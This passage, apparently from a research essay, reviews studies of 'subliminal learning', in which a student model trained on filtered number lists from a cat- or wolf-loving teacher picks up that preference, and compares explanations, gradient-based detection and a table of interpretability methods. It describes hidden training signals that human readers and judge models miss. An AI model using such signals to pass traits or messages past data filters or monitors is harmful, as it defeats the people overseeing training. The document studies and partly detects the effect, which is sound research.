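Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an extreme case, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. Then they train a "student", originally the same model, on 10,000 of these lists. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

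People can't see a preference for cats by reading the lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also couldn't identify the preference by having another model judge the lists or by giving a model the lists in its prompt. The lists influenced the student model when it was trained on them, but reading them doesn't reveal how.

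Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposal was that some number tokens are entangled with animal words, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer didn't require this entanglement. Most of the effect came from a few tokens where the biased teacher and the original model would make different predictions.

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to *LoRA*, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complicated it can be. The preference transferred best at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

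The result also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. One student was trained on lists from a teacher that favored wolves, with a prompt that said it was ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt said it was Qwen. As with *whisky* and *lake*, testing with a single cue would be misleading about what the student had learned.

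In students trained with the Qwen prompt, much of the effect depended on the word "Qwen". Applying the LoRA correction only at that word recovered most of the preference for cats or eagles, while applying it everywhere else left almost none.

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the signal in the numbers comes from accidental connections in the model's weights, not from meaningful associations such as cats having nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. They expected the noise to drown out meaningful associations but to add accidental connections that both models would share. The transferred preference became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

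The noise might also have made the student easier to change by any kind of training. The researchers could check this by training noisy and normal models on text that openly states a preference and comparing how much each changes.

The two explanations are compatible, because LoRA may determine whether the student picks up a signal that accidental connections put into the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe used LoRA for all their students, so their results don't show what happens without it. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and searched for training settings that worked. The failure to find transfer after training all the weights could therefore also depend on the settings. Cloud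 and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's models too, but OpenAI doesn't say how its training service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA was responsible.

Hadley and Gultepe also found that they could detect some of the hidden signals before training. When they created the teacher's preference by adding a vector to its activity, the original model's average gradients on the resulting numbers correlated with that vector. The activity alone showed no such correlation. Gradients, which influence functions also use, can reveal an effect of training text that isn't apparent from reading it. Scoring each list separately would be harder, because one list may contribute very little to a preference that builds up over 10,000 lists.

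### The methods side by side

In the table, "patching" includes related changes to internal activity, such as J-space swaps.

| Method | What it detects | Meaning of "processed" it supports | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The model responds differently to an old item and a foil | Encoded, if the test compares losses; reportable, if it asks the model | The foils differ in date or style | The trace is weak, or the question is a bad cue |
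| Recall | The model can produce the item | Encoded | The item was easy to guess | One wrong token ruins the attempt |
| Report | The model's account of what it noticed or relied on | Reportable, if the account changes with the facts | A plausible account of a method the model didn't use | The instructions or scoring exclude a true answer |
| Linear probe | A classifier can read the information from internal activity | Encoded | The classifier learned the words or a related property | The information is at another layer or in a form the probe can't read |
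| Patching | Changing internal activity changes the output | Used | The change puts the model in a state it would never normally enter | Another copy of the information is enough |
| Prompt attribution by deletion | Sentences whose absence makes the answer less probable | Used | The deletion changes only the wording of the answer | Another sentence says the same thing |
| Training-data attribution by influence functions | Texts that would change the answer if they had more importance in training | Used, during training | The text was never in the training data | The model knows the text so well that its gradient is near zero |
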